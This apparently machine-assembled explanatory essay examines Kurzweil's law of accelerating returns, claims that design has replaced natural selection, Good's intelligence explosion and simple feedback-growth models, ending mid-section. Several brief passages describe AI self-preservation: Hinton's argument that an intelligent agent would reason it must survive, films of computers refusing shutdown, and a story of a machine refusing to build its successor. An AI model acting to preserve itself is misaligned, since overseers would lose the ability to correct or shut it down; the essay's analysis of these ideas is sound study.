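# Accelerating Returns, Natural Selection and the Growth of Machine Intelligence

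## What do the two claims say, and where do they come from?

The law of accelerating returns, which the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil named in 1999, holds that technological progress grows exponentially or faster because people use each generation of tools to develop the next more quickly. If this is right, machine intelligence will soon match human intelligence and then far exceed it. Kurzweil and others use the term "technological singularity" for the period that would follow, when change would be too fast for unaided humans to follow.

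A second claim, about biology, often comes with the first. Until now, brains have improved only as fast as natural selection could improve them, which is very slowly. Engineers now design thinking machines. The argument is that design has therefore taken over from natural selection, whose slow pace no longer limits the growth of intelligence.

Neither claim entails the other. Progress could speed itself up while selection continued to shape machines, and machines could escape selection entirely but improve very slowly. Each claim also depends on a term that people use loosely, "exponential" in one and "natural selection" in the other.

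### Four kinds of growth

A quantity that is 1 today and will be 2 in ten years could be growing by any of four quite different rules.

Linear growth adds the same amount every decade, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. If that factor is two, the doubling time stays at ten years. In double exponential growth, the rate of growth rises exponentially. The quantity might, for example, double once in the first decade, twice in the second and four times in the third. Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation continued to hold. If each doubling takes half as long as the last (ten years, then five, then two and a half), an endless series of doublings fits into twenty years.

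| Year | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 128 | no value |
| 40 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | no value |

With t counted in decades, the formulas are 1 + t, 2^t, 2^(2^t − 1) and 2/(2 − t).

At year 15 all four values still lie between 2.5 and 4. It would be hard to tell from a short, noisy record which rule produced it, yet the forecasts for year 40 range from 5 to undefined.

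Double exponential and hyperbolic growth are easy to confuse because doubling times shrink in both. Under the double exponential rule above, successive doublings take about 10, 5.9, 4.2 and 3.2 years. These times shrink too slowly for their sum to have a limit, so the quantity eventually becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Of the two, only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a function has no proper value, usually because it has gone to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives this as the origin of the word. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims double exponential growth and accepts that growth rates stay finite. His Singularity would only look like a vertical line to people living before it.

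### Natural selection, and three ways of leaving it behind

Natural selection is the change in a population that results from three conditions: its members differ (variation), copies resemble their originals (inheritance), and some variants leave more copies than others. If one bacterium in a hundred carries a variant that leaves two descendants per generation while the others leave one, the variant makes up more than half the population after seven generations (128 against 99) and about 91% after ten. None of the three conditions requires planning, genes or living bodies.

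People who say that AI has left natural selection behind may mean any of three things.

One claim is that design improves minds faster than natural selection did. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argues for it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than selection works, because every trial has to happen in the world itself. Humans can run trials in their heads, and Vinge thinks this lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. The best analogy he can see is that a machine running the same trials at much higher speed would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals. He does not measure the "thousands", and the comparison assumes that thinking speed is what limits progress, but faster thinking would not shorten an experiment that takes a year to run.

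Another meaning is that natural selection limited brains in ways that don't apply to machines. Brains had to serve survival and reproduction, which also limited the resources they could use. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this idea in *Rise of the Robots* (1999) to explain why computers beat people so easily at arithmetic and yet, at the end of the 1990s, were so bad at recognising objects and finding their way around. He argued that because human ancestors had to find food, escape predators, mate and protect their young, evolution turned the brain into a superb but special-purpose computer. A brain also has to fit through a birth canal and run on what its owner eats, while a data centre does not. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec had suggested that humanity, by building reasoning robots, might be said to have "shaken off some of its inherited limitations". His example counts partly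 against the idea of a brake, though, because hundreds of millions of years of selection had given brains the very abilities that machines then lacked.

The last meaning is that AI systems acquire no evolved drives, because no selection acts on them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued this in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Animals that wanted to survive left more offspring, and in social species the survival instinct brought an urge to dominate others. In their view, AI has neither because it never had to evolve. *The Selfish Machine*, a forum essay, quotes LeCun as saying that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". Boudry (2026) takes the same position in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, against the many films in which a computer refuses to be switched off.

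Any of these three ideas (faster design, freedom from biological limits, absence of drives) could be true without the others. Dog breeders, for example, changed the wolf much faster than natural selection had, but the dog kept its appetites. Only the first two ideas bear on how fast machine intelligence will grow; the third is about what machines would want, and people mostly use it to reassure. Even so, people argue from one idea to another. A philosophy paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, reports the optimists' argument that because digital systems are free of the limits of human brain architecture, there is no reason to expect them to have human-like drives for dominance. But freedom from those limits has no bearing on whether a machine wants power. The conclusion depends entirely on the further premise that natural selection did not produce the machine.

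Even if that premise is true, it might not be enough. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will work out that it must survive to finish the tasks people gave it. If Hinton is right, a machine could come to act for its own survival without having evolved. Whether selection acts on AI systems is therefore a separate question from whether they would lack a wish to survive without it.

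### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with his friend, the Hungarian-American mathematician, about how accelerating technology and changes in human life gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Writers often quote this as von Neumann's own sentence, but it is Ulam's summary of an undated conversation, and he does not say which of them supplied the word. The passage comes directly after von Neumann's worry that civilisation might one day stop valuing abstract science, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge also noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, without any superhuman intellect.

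The argument about machines came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM dated June 1959, he said that people could set a sufficiently good machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly follow. Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave his full statement of the argument. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design machines better than people can. Those machines could then design even better ones, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would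 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for this, and much of his argument depends on it, because it is his step from machines that match people to machines that far surpass them. He also mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He thought this would not stop the process, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

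Good was less successful as a forecaster. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His guess about how it would be built has held up better. He expected a vast artificial neural network that would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it roughly as one teaches a child.

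Moravec (1988) brought evolution into the discussion with *Mind Children*. He expected robots that could carry on human culture, including their own construction and ever faster self-improvement, without people or the genes that built people. This would leave human DNA "out of a job". The book is a main source of the claim that design replaces natural selection, but Moravec did not say that selection ends. He wrote that DNA would have lost an evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor, which is itself a form of selection. In 1988 he expected human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010, but ten years later he moved his date for human-level AI to 2040.

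Vinge had used the word "singularity" in this sense since the early 1980s, and his 1993 paper, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, spread it widely. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the event and listed four ways to get there: computers that become intelligent, large computer networks that become intelligent together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also described how he might be wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed. In that case, hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s because nobody could automate increasingly complex chip design, and the world would be left with very powerful computers that never "woke up".

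Kurzweil connected these ideas to a long historical curve. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) set out the law of accelerating returns, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added two dated predictions, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. He predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ...", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*. By 2045, he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He calls this later event the Singularity.

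### A trend is not an explosion

Von Neumann described an accelerating trend in the history of technology as a whole, while Good argued for an intelligence explosion that would begin when machines became good enough at designing machines. Kurzweil's readers often mistake the two for a single claim.

Either could happen without the other. For most of history, people have used earlier tools to make better ones, and no tool has designed its successor unaided. That could continue for another century, at a rising pace, without any explosion. Or technology could stagnate for decades, and a single machine with enough skill at machine design would still start Good's process, since neither of his two steps depends on a long-run trend. The two claims therefore need different evidence. A chart of computing prices since 1900 is evidence about the trend, but it has little bearing on whether an AI system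 doing AI research produces improvements worth more than the resources it uses.

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) complained that talk of a singularity was confused, and sorted it into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge, for whom nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do) and the intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky himself). He argued that the three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. In the strong form of accelerating change, technology follows smooth curves, so a forecaster can date future inventions fairly precisely. In the strong form of the intelligence explosion, each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fission in a critical mass of uranium. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to about ten in all before the process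 died out. If it were above 1, the process would keep growing until it met a physical limit, and it need not follow a smooth curve.

More recent writers divide the explosion further, by what AI has to improve to sustain it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three cases. In a software explosion, it is enough for AI to improve AI programs. The second type also needs AI to improve chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, needs AI to improve chip production as well. Software has the shortest delays and will probably be automated first, while new chip factories take the longest to build. A person could therefore expect one of these explosions and doubt another.

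Yudkowsky's point casts doubt on Kurzweil's two dates. If a machine can do everything a human can in 2029, it can do AI research. By Good's reasoning, the runaway should start at about that point, and it is hard to see why it would need sixteen more years. Kurzweil does expect machines to improve themselves, but his dates come from extending curves that human engineers produced. If the explosion is real, progress after 2029 should be faster than those curves predict. Otherwise, Kurzweil needs some other reason to expect the curves to continue.

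## How does Kurzweil argue from evolution to machine intelligence?

Kurzweil expects his curves to continue because of a theory about evolution, which he set out in his 2001 essay. He argues that every kind of evolution speeds itself up, and that technology, including computing, does the same because it is a kind of evolution. He projects from his trend that a cheap computer would match the raw processing power of a human brain in the early 2020s. Engineers would then give it human abilities, mainly by copying how the brain works.

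### Technology as a continuation of evolution

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts with positive feedback. He argues that the methods one stage of evolution produces help create the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. The "returns", meaning the speed, cost-effectiveness or general power of the process, also rise exponentially. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and this further feedback makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. Biological evolution is one such process, and technology is another, which grew out of biological evolution and continues it.

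According to Kurzweil, "order" also increases throughout. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) defines order as information that fits a purpose. The purpose is survival for living things and making money for a program that picks investments. The pattern 010101 is regular but carries almost no information. A recording of radiation from space carries plenty of information, but doubling its length doesn't make it serve any purpose better. A simple scientific theory can have more order than a complicated one if it ties more ideas together.

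He then reasons that because evolution builds on its own order, and can draw new options from the disorder around it, order must increase exponentially. This does not follow, because a process that builds on its own results may also grow more slowly or faster than exponentially, depending on how much each result helps with the next. He also gives no unit for order, so nobody can check whether the order of a genome or a computer doubles at regular intervals. Some of the returns do have units, and he offers the most data for one of these, the price-performance of computers.

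Kurzweil's evidence that technology continues biological evolution is that the intervals between major advances have shrunk. The first steps of life took billions of years, new animal body plans took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000, a major change in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 it took only a few years. Kurzweil writes that when a species that could make technology appeared, the pace became "too fast for evolution through DNA-guided protein synthesis", and evolution continued through technology.

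Kurzweil is right that technology can change faster than anatomy. Even a very useful gene needs many generations to become common, and a human generation lasts more than twenty years, while an invention can spread within one lifetime. People also keep records, so each generation can start from what the last one knew, and Kurzweil uses this to distinguish human technology from the tools of other animals. But these differences do not show that a single acceleration runs through both biology and technology. The "pace" of change did not exist apart from the organisms and inventions, so it could not have outgrown DNA and moved on to something quicker. The series also joins two different measurements, the time that new organisms took to evolve and the time that inventions took to spread, and its smoothness depends heavily on which events a person includes.

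The idea of continuation also fits badly with the claim that design has replaced natural selection. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil wrote that "Humans have beaten evolution", because engineers were creating intelligent machines in much less time than evolution took to create people. His general law, however, requires evolution to continue in the machines. He can hold both views if "evolution" in the law means any cumulative improvement, planned or unplanned. But in that sense, genes and microchips may have little in common except that both accumulate changes, and acceleration in one would be weak evidence for acceleration in the other.

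### From S-curves to an exponential

Exponential trends usually end, and Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. He uses "paradigm" to mean one method of solving a problem, such as making computers faster by shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, in which improvement starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as the method approaches its limit. By then, people are already funding possible replacements, one of which begins a new S-curve. The long-term exponential trend consists of these S-curves joined end to end.

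The vacuum tube is Kurzweil's clearest example. In the 1950s engineers made computers cheaper and faster by shrinking the tubes, until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. Around 1960, transistors already had a strong niche market in portable radios, so the next method was in production before the old one reached its limit.

Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the last. When Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 famous machines from the twentieth century, he found that growth had continued through all four changes of paradigm. His points curved upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight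 line. By his estimate, speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

A supply of new paradigms is not enough to make doubling times shrink. Each new paradigm also has to bring a larger gain than the last or level off sooner, and S-curves don't guarantee either. Suppose that each paradigm lasts 20 years and multiplies price-performance by 1,000, which is a doubling about every two years. If later paradigms multiply it by only 100 and then by 10, a new method still arrives every 20 years, but growth slows. Kurzweil's evidence is that new methods took over in time on at least four occasions in computing. In other technologies they have not. Most airliners, for example, still cruise at about the speed of 1960s jets.

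Kurzweil made predictions that critics could test. He predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would be the sixth paradigm, with carbon nanotubes, optical computing and quantum computing among the possible technologies. If price-performance slowed as flat chips approached their limits, and no new method restored the old rate, his account of paradigm shifts would have failed in the field where he thought it strongest.

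Even with new methods, growth might run out of resources. Rabbits in Australia multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". The first is its own growing order, since each stage provides better tools for the next, as when engineers use design software to develop new computers. The second is the "chaos" of its surroundings, which provides new options. In biology these come from mutations and changing environments, and in technology from human ingenuity and changing markets. By 2008, in Scientific American, he was calling both resources "essentially without limit".

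Both of these are sources of ideas, but the rabbits starved because they ran out of food. A chip factory needs money, electricity, materials and trained staff, and more new designs would not provide them. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit computation, and expects this to become an issue within a couple of centuries, though not in this one. But technology may meet another limit first. Ideas could become a bottleneck if each new one took more research to find than the last, and economists can measure whether that is happening.

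### Twenty thousand years of progress

The essay's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil does not show the sum, but it is easy to rebuild from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Suppose that each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then brings 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the next brings 10 × 4 = 40, and the tenth brings 10 × 1,024 = 10,240. The total is

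10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its final value only at the end of each decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil seems to have used the first method elsewhere too. He says that a century of progress will take only 25 years, and (10 × 2) + (10 × 4) + (5 × 8) is exactly 100. With a smooth rise, it would take 30 years.

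The choice of method matters much less than the assumption that the doubling continues for a hundred years. Half of the 20,460 years of progress come from the 2090s. If the rate stopped rising in 2050 and stayed at 32 times its level in 2000, the generous method would give about 2,200 years for the century, which is still a great deal of change but only about a tenth of the headline figure.

The ten-year doubling also conflicts with other numbers in the essay. Kurzweil says that the time a paradigm shift takes is halving every decade and that by 2001 a shift took a few years. If a shift took three years in 2000 and that time had halved every decade, a shift would have taken 96 years in 1950 and about 3,000 years in 1900. Yet he says a shift took a century or two in the year 1000. He could answer that the ten-year doubling is recent, since he adds that the acceleration is itself increasing.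 But in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) equates the progress of the whole twentieth century to about twenty years at the 2000 rate, down from the 25 he gave in 2001. He gets the newer figure by running the ten-year doubling back to 1900, since 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) is almost exactly 20.

The doubling can be tested only if someone defines what counts as a paradigm shift and measures how long each one took. Without that, a historian couldn't check claims about "a year of progress".

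### The model and its algebra

For computing, Kurzweil goes further and offers a mathematical model. V stands for price-performance, the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys. W stands for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that price-performance is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to price-performance, because better computers help people to design better computers:

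V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants and dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge grows. Putting the first equation into the second gives

dW/dt = C₁C₂W, and therefore W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t),

where W₀ is the knowledge that exists at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth. The essay leaves out W₀ and adds up knowledge from zero, which taken literally would keep it at zero for ever, but a starting stock repairs that.

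To explain why his data curve upward, Kurzweil adds money. More capable products sell better, so companies invest more in making them. He had seen this at his own speech-recognition company, where the previous version of a product sold for perhaps a quarter of the price of the current one, and the company could not even give away the version before that. He therefore assumes that spending on computation, N, grows exponentially. With spending at the start as the unit, N = e^(kt), and knowledge now grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is spending times price-performance:

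dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂e^(kt)W

Dividing by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is C₁C₂e^(kt), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from 0 to t gives

W = W₀ · exp[(C₁C₂/k)(e^(kt) − 1)].

This is a true double exponential, because the exponent contains an exponential. Price-performance follows the same path, since V is proportional to W.

Kurzweil gives a different answer in the essay. After merging constants, he writes V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and calls it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). It is exponential in t², and its relative growth rate increases only linearly with time. With a base of 2, 2^(t²) and the double exponential 2^(2^t) both equal 65,536 at t = 4, but at t = 10 the first is 2^100 and the second is 2^1,024.

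The slip is in the algebra and does not affect the reasoning, since his assumptions lead to a double exponential. Kurzweil (2005) derives the model again with differential equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, and reaches the correct form. In the book's acknowledgements, he thanks Paul Linsay for reviewing the mathematics.

He calls the assumption V = C₁W conservative, because innovations often multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. But the assumption also keeps his model finite. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a note that tests several relations between V and W, growth is exponential when V equals W but reaches infinity at a finite date if V rises somewhat more steeply. Kurzweil shows in his own appendix that knowledge growing in proportion to W^a, with a greater than 1, would also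 become infinite at a definite time. He rejects that case because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data look to him like a double exponential. He instead proposes a smaller network effect, proportional to W log W, which again produces a double exponential.

The model has a more serious problem when it meets his own data. The curve that Kurzweil fits to the twentieth-century machines is separate from the faulty formula and is a genuine double exponential:

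calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve gives about one calculation a day in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000, and its growth rate of price-performance becomes 3.4 times as large in a century. In the model, this growth rate is proportional to spending on computation, so spending should have grown by only the same factor. Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. The model would then require nearly $280 billion a year in 1900, in the same dollars, when people computed with census tabulators and office calculators.

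Spending must have risen far more than 3.4-fold, so extra money and knowledge must have sped up progress much less than the model assumes. The designers of early machines also didn't depend on computers. Kurzweil himself says that people designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand. The fitted curve may still describe the century well, but the model gives it little support, so relying on the curve mostly means relying on extrapolation.

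### A brain for a thousand dollars

To turn the curve into dates for machine intelligence, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. His estimate multiplies three numbers. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each neuron has about 10^3 connections, and each connection performs about 200 calculations per second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

He multiplies his estimate for one brain by ten billion to get 2 × 10^26 for the human race. The years below are his, and the doubling times follow from his fitted curve.

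| Computing power | Price | Year | Doubling time on the curve by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 | 11 months |
| One human brain | one cent | 2037 | 9 months |
| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 | 8 months |
| All human brains | one cent | 2059 | 7 months |

The brain estimate looks like the weakest number here, because nobody knows whether one signal across one connection amounts to one calculation. By 2005 Kurzweil was using two figures, 10^16 for reproducing what each region of the brain does and 10^19 for simulating every connection in detail. But the dates depend little on the estimate, because a factor of 1,000 is only ten doublings on a fast exponential. According to Kurzweil, an estimate 1,000 times too low would delay the first date by about nine years, and one a million times too low would delay it by 17.

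The dates depend much more on the growth rate. If the doubling time had stayed at the fitted curve's value for 2000, about fourteen and a half months, the computing power of one human brain would cost $1,000 in about 2028 instead of 2023, and that of all human brains would cost $1,000 in about 2068 instead of 2049. Later dates therefore depend more on growth being double exponential rather than exponential. The record of computer prices provides a direct test of whether it is.

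The comparison depends on what counts as a calculation. From 2000 onward, Kurzweil's figures assume the simple operations of a neural network, which he thought would cost at least 100 times less than a processor's ordinary operations. He estimated that this assumption makes the dates about six years earlier. The essay's main text gives slightly different dates, with personal computers matching a brain around 2020 and $1,000 buying the power of all brains by 2050. In Scientific American, the 2050 date became 2055.

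### From hardware to intelligence

Kurzweil writes that having the processing power of a brain is a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for a computer to think, and that the software of intelligence matters even more. He also sets a high standard for human-level ability, which includes music, art, physical movement and responding properly to emotion. The dates in the table are therefore predictions about hardware, not human-level AI. Sufficient hardware could arrive before those dates, because one simulation of part of the brain's hearing system needed about 1,000 times less computation than the neurons it imitated could in theory perform.

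Kurzweil's preferred way to get the software is to reverse-engineer the brain, working out its methods in enough detail to reproduce them in a machine. Researchers could freeze a brain and scan it in very thin slices. Scanners outside the skull would improve as computing got cheaper, and by about 2030 he expected robots the size of blood cells to travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections from close up. He expected complete maps of the brain's neurons and connections in the 2020s, so the claim can be tested this decade.

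Kurzweil argues, against critics who said the brain was too complicated to copy, that its initial design has to fit into the human genome, which holds about a billion bytes, much of it repetitive. He estimates that the part describing the brain would come to about 100 million bytes without the repetition, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. *celebrating* (2020), an anniversary selection of his essays, gives 23 million bytes for the whole compressed genome. Such a small description can produce such a complex organ because the genome specifies a growth process with a lot of randomness, and the infant brain then organises itself by keeping some connections and losing others as it interacts with the world.

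The genome's short length is a good argument that the brain's design is not infinitely complex, but a weaker argument that engineers will soon understand it. A short description can still be very hard to interpret and take a long time to decipher, and the genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to carry out its instructions.

Kurzweil has some working examples. The researcher Lloyd Watts built a hearing simulation that follows five parallel pathways in the brain and can locate and identify sounds in real time. In San Diego, researchers wired electronic neurons into a network with neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as a purely biological one. These results show that people can model some parts of nervous systems well. But the largest simulated clusters that Kurzweil mentions had thousands of neurons,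 while a human brain has a hundred billion. To get from one to the other, he assumes that this kind of work also scales up exponentially.

Kurzweil gives much less evidence for software than for hardware. His table for speech-recognition programs shows the price falling from $5,000 in 1985 to $50 in 2000 while the vocabulary rose from 1,000 words to 100,000. That improvement is impressive, but the table covers only one product at three dates, and he does not show that other kinds of software improved at a similar rate.

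The essay gives much less space to another route, in which large neural networks would be combined with other methods to model language and knowledge. Kurzweil thought that computers would be able to read and understand texts on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This fairly describes how companies came to train large language models twenty years later. The success of those models supports his general expectation that neural networks and cheap computing would produce capable machines, but it gives little support to his view that copying the brain in detail was the most promising way.

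Kurzweil says that once a machine reaches human level, it will "necessarily soar past it", mainly because machines can copy what they have learned to other machines. A person who learns French cannot transfer the knowledge to someone else's brain. But engineers at his company spent years training one research computer on thousands of hours of recorded speech, and any customer could then download the trained patterns in seconds. Machines also work faster than neurons and remember facts exactly.

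The premise about copying is sound, and developers now routinely copy trained AI models. But it proves less than "necessarily" suggests. A million copies of one able researcher could do far more work than the original and could share whatever any of them learned. The group would be far ahead of any individual person, but it might still be unable to keep designing minds better than its own. To show that it could, Kurzweil needs Good's argument about machines that improve machines.

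### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still presents technology as a further stage of the process that produced DNA and then brains. To contrast the speed of these stages, he says that evolution added about a cubic inch of brain every 100,000 years, while the price-performance of computing doubles about every sixteen months. The comparison illustrates the difference in speed, but it sets linear growth against exponential growth. He also still expects new technologies to take over when transistors reach their physical limits.

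Kurzweil's law has become narrower since 2001, when it covered every evolutionary process and all of technology. In 2024 he describes it as a law about information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. A Cato Institute review of the book likewise describes the law as a claim about certain technologies that create feedback loops. This version is easier to defend because airliners are no longer a counterexample. But the history of life also provides less support for it, because a rule about information technologies does not have to hold for the Cambrian explosion.

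Kurzweil's curve has changed more than his wording. The 2001 essay emphasized that price-performance did not follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The chart in the 2024 book, which runs from 1939 to 2023, shows what he calls a "roughly straight line", and he told Science Friday the same thing when explaining why his forecasts had been better than other people's. A straight line on that scale means plain exponential growth. Starting in 1939 leaves out most of the slow early decades that helped bend the older chart. The sixteen-month doubling time is also longer than the one year he reported in 2001. It agrees with his statement that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, which is a little over thirteen doublings in eighteen years.

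Despite the straighter curve, Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. With plain exponential growth, the hardware milestones of the 2040s would arrive many years later. The 2045 date therefore now needs other support, such as faster progress in software or AI systems that improve themselves, which he expects in the 2030s.

He has also become more specific about what his 2029 forecast requires. A machine must pass a strict version of Turing's imitation game, in which judges question it and human beings by text and try to tell them apart. He agreed the rules for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. According to *Ray Kurzweil's New Book* (Losey, 2024), Kurzweil thought three weaknesses still held AI back in 2024: models forgot earlier parts of a long exchange, lacked a robust sense of how the physical world works, and missed social cues such as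 tone of voice and humour. More computing helps with the first, since a model needs memory and processing power to handle a longer text. He has no measured curve for common sense or social understanding comparable to the one for price-performance, so the 2029 forecast depends on evidence about AI systems themselves.

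## When does self-reinforcing growth become explosive, and when does it slow?

I. J. Good expected machines to keep designing better machines, and Kurzweil expects tools to keep producing better tools. Both describe feedback loops, but growth in a feedback loop can explode, hold steady or slow down, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next.

### The feedback exponent

The simplest equation for such a loop is

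dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the amount of computation a dollar buys, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. The constant c scales that speed. The feedback exponent p measures how strongly the present level speeds further improvement. If p = 0, the technology gains the same amount every year. If p = 1, a technology that is twice as good improves twice as fast, and if p = 2, it improves four times as fast.

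Starting from A = 1, the solution is A = e^(ct) when p = 1. For any other p it is

A = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1 − p)).

When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises as a power of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential. When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks and the power outside it is negative, so A goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, at t = 1/((p − 1)c). With c = 0.1 a year, the three cases look like this:

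| p | A after 10 years | A after 20 years | First three doublings take (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 4 | infinite | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before. If p is above 1, the doublings get shorter by a constant factor, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

The word "accelerating" can describe all three rows. With p = 0.5, the technology's yearly gain rises from 0.1 in the first year to 0.2 by year 20, but its growth rate falls from 10% to 5% a year. The growth rate rises only when p is above 1.

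Small differences in p lead to large differences in A over time. With p at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, A reaches 6.2, 7.4 and 9.3 after 20 years, but about 1,000, 22,000 and infinity after 100. Doubling the constant c halves the time A takes to reach any given level, but no value of c makes slowing growth explosive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI research as a series of development cycles, reports a similar result for its simplest model, in which more productive research speeds progress up without making it self-amplifying.

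Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the unit used to measure it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, so the same progress would look exponential in one unit and linear in the other. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and although changing the unit cannot remove an infinity, it can easily make steady growth look like acceleration or stagnation.

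In the basic version of Kurzweil's model, knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so p = 1. Each improvement helps with the next, yet growth is only exponential. A feedback loop is therefore weak evidence for an explosion. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) observes, almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement.

Kurzweil gets faster growth by adding spending that rises exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, finds it unclear why spending should not also rise with knowledge, as it would if better technology made the economy richer. Even if spending rose only as knowledge to the power 0.1, p would be 1.1 and the model would reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg also shows that squaring the logarithm in Kurzweil's W log W formula is enough to turn double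 exponential growth into growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. In models like these, where improvements take effect at once, growth is double exponential only if the feedback falls within a very narrow range.

### Adding the researchers

The equation so far leaves out the people who do the research. Economists often use a version that the American economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

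dA/dt = c·S^λ·A^(1 − β)

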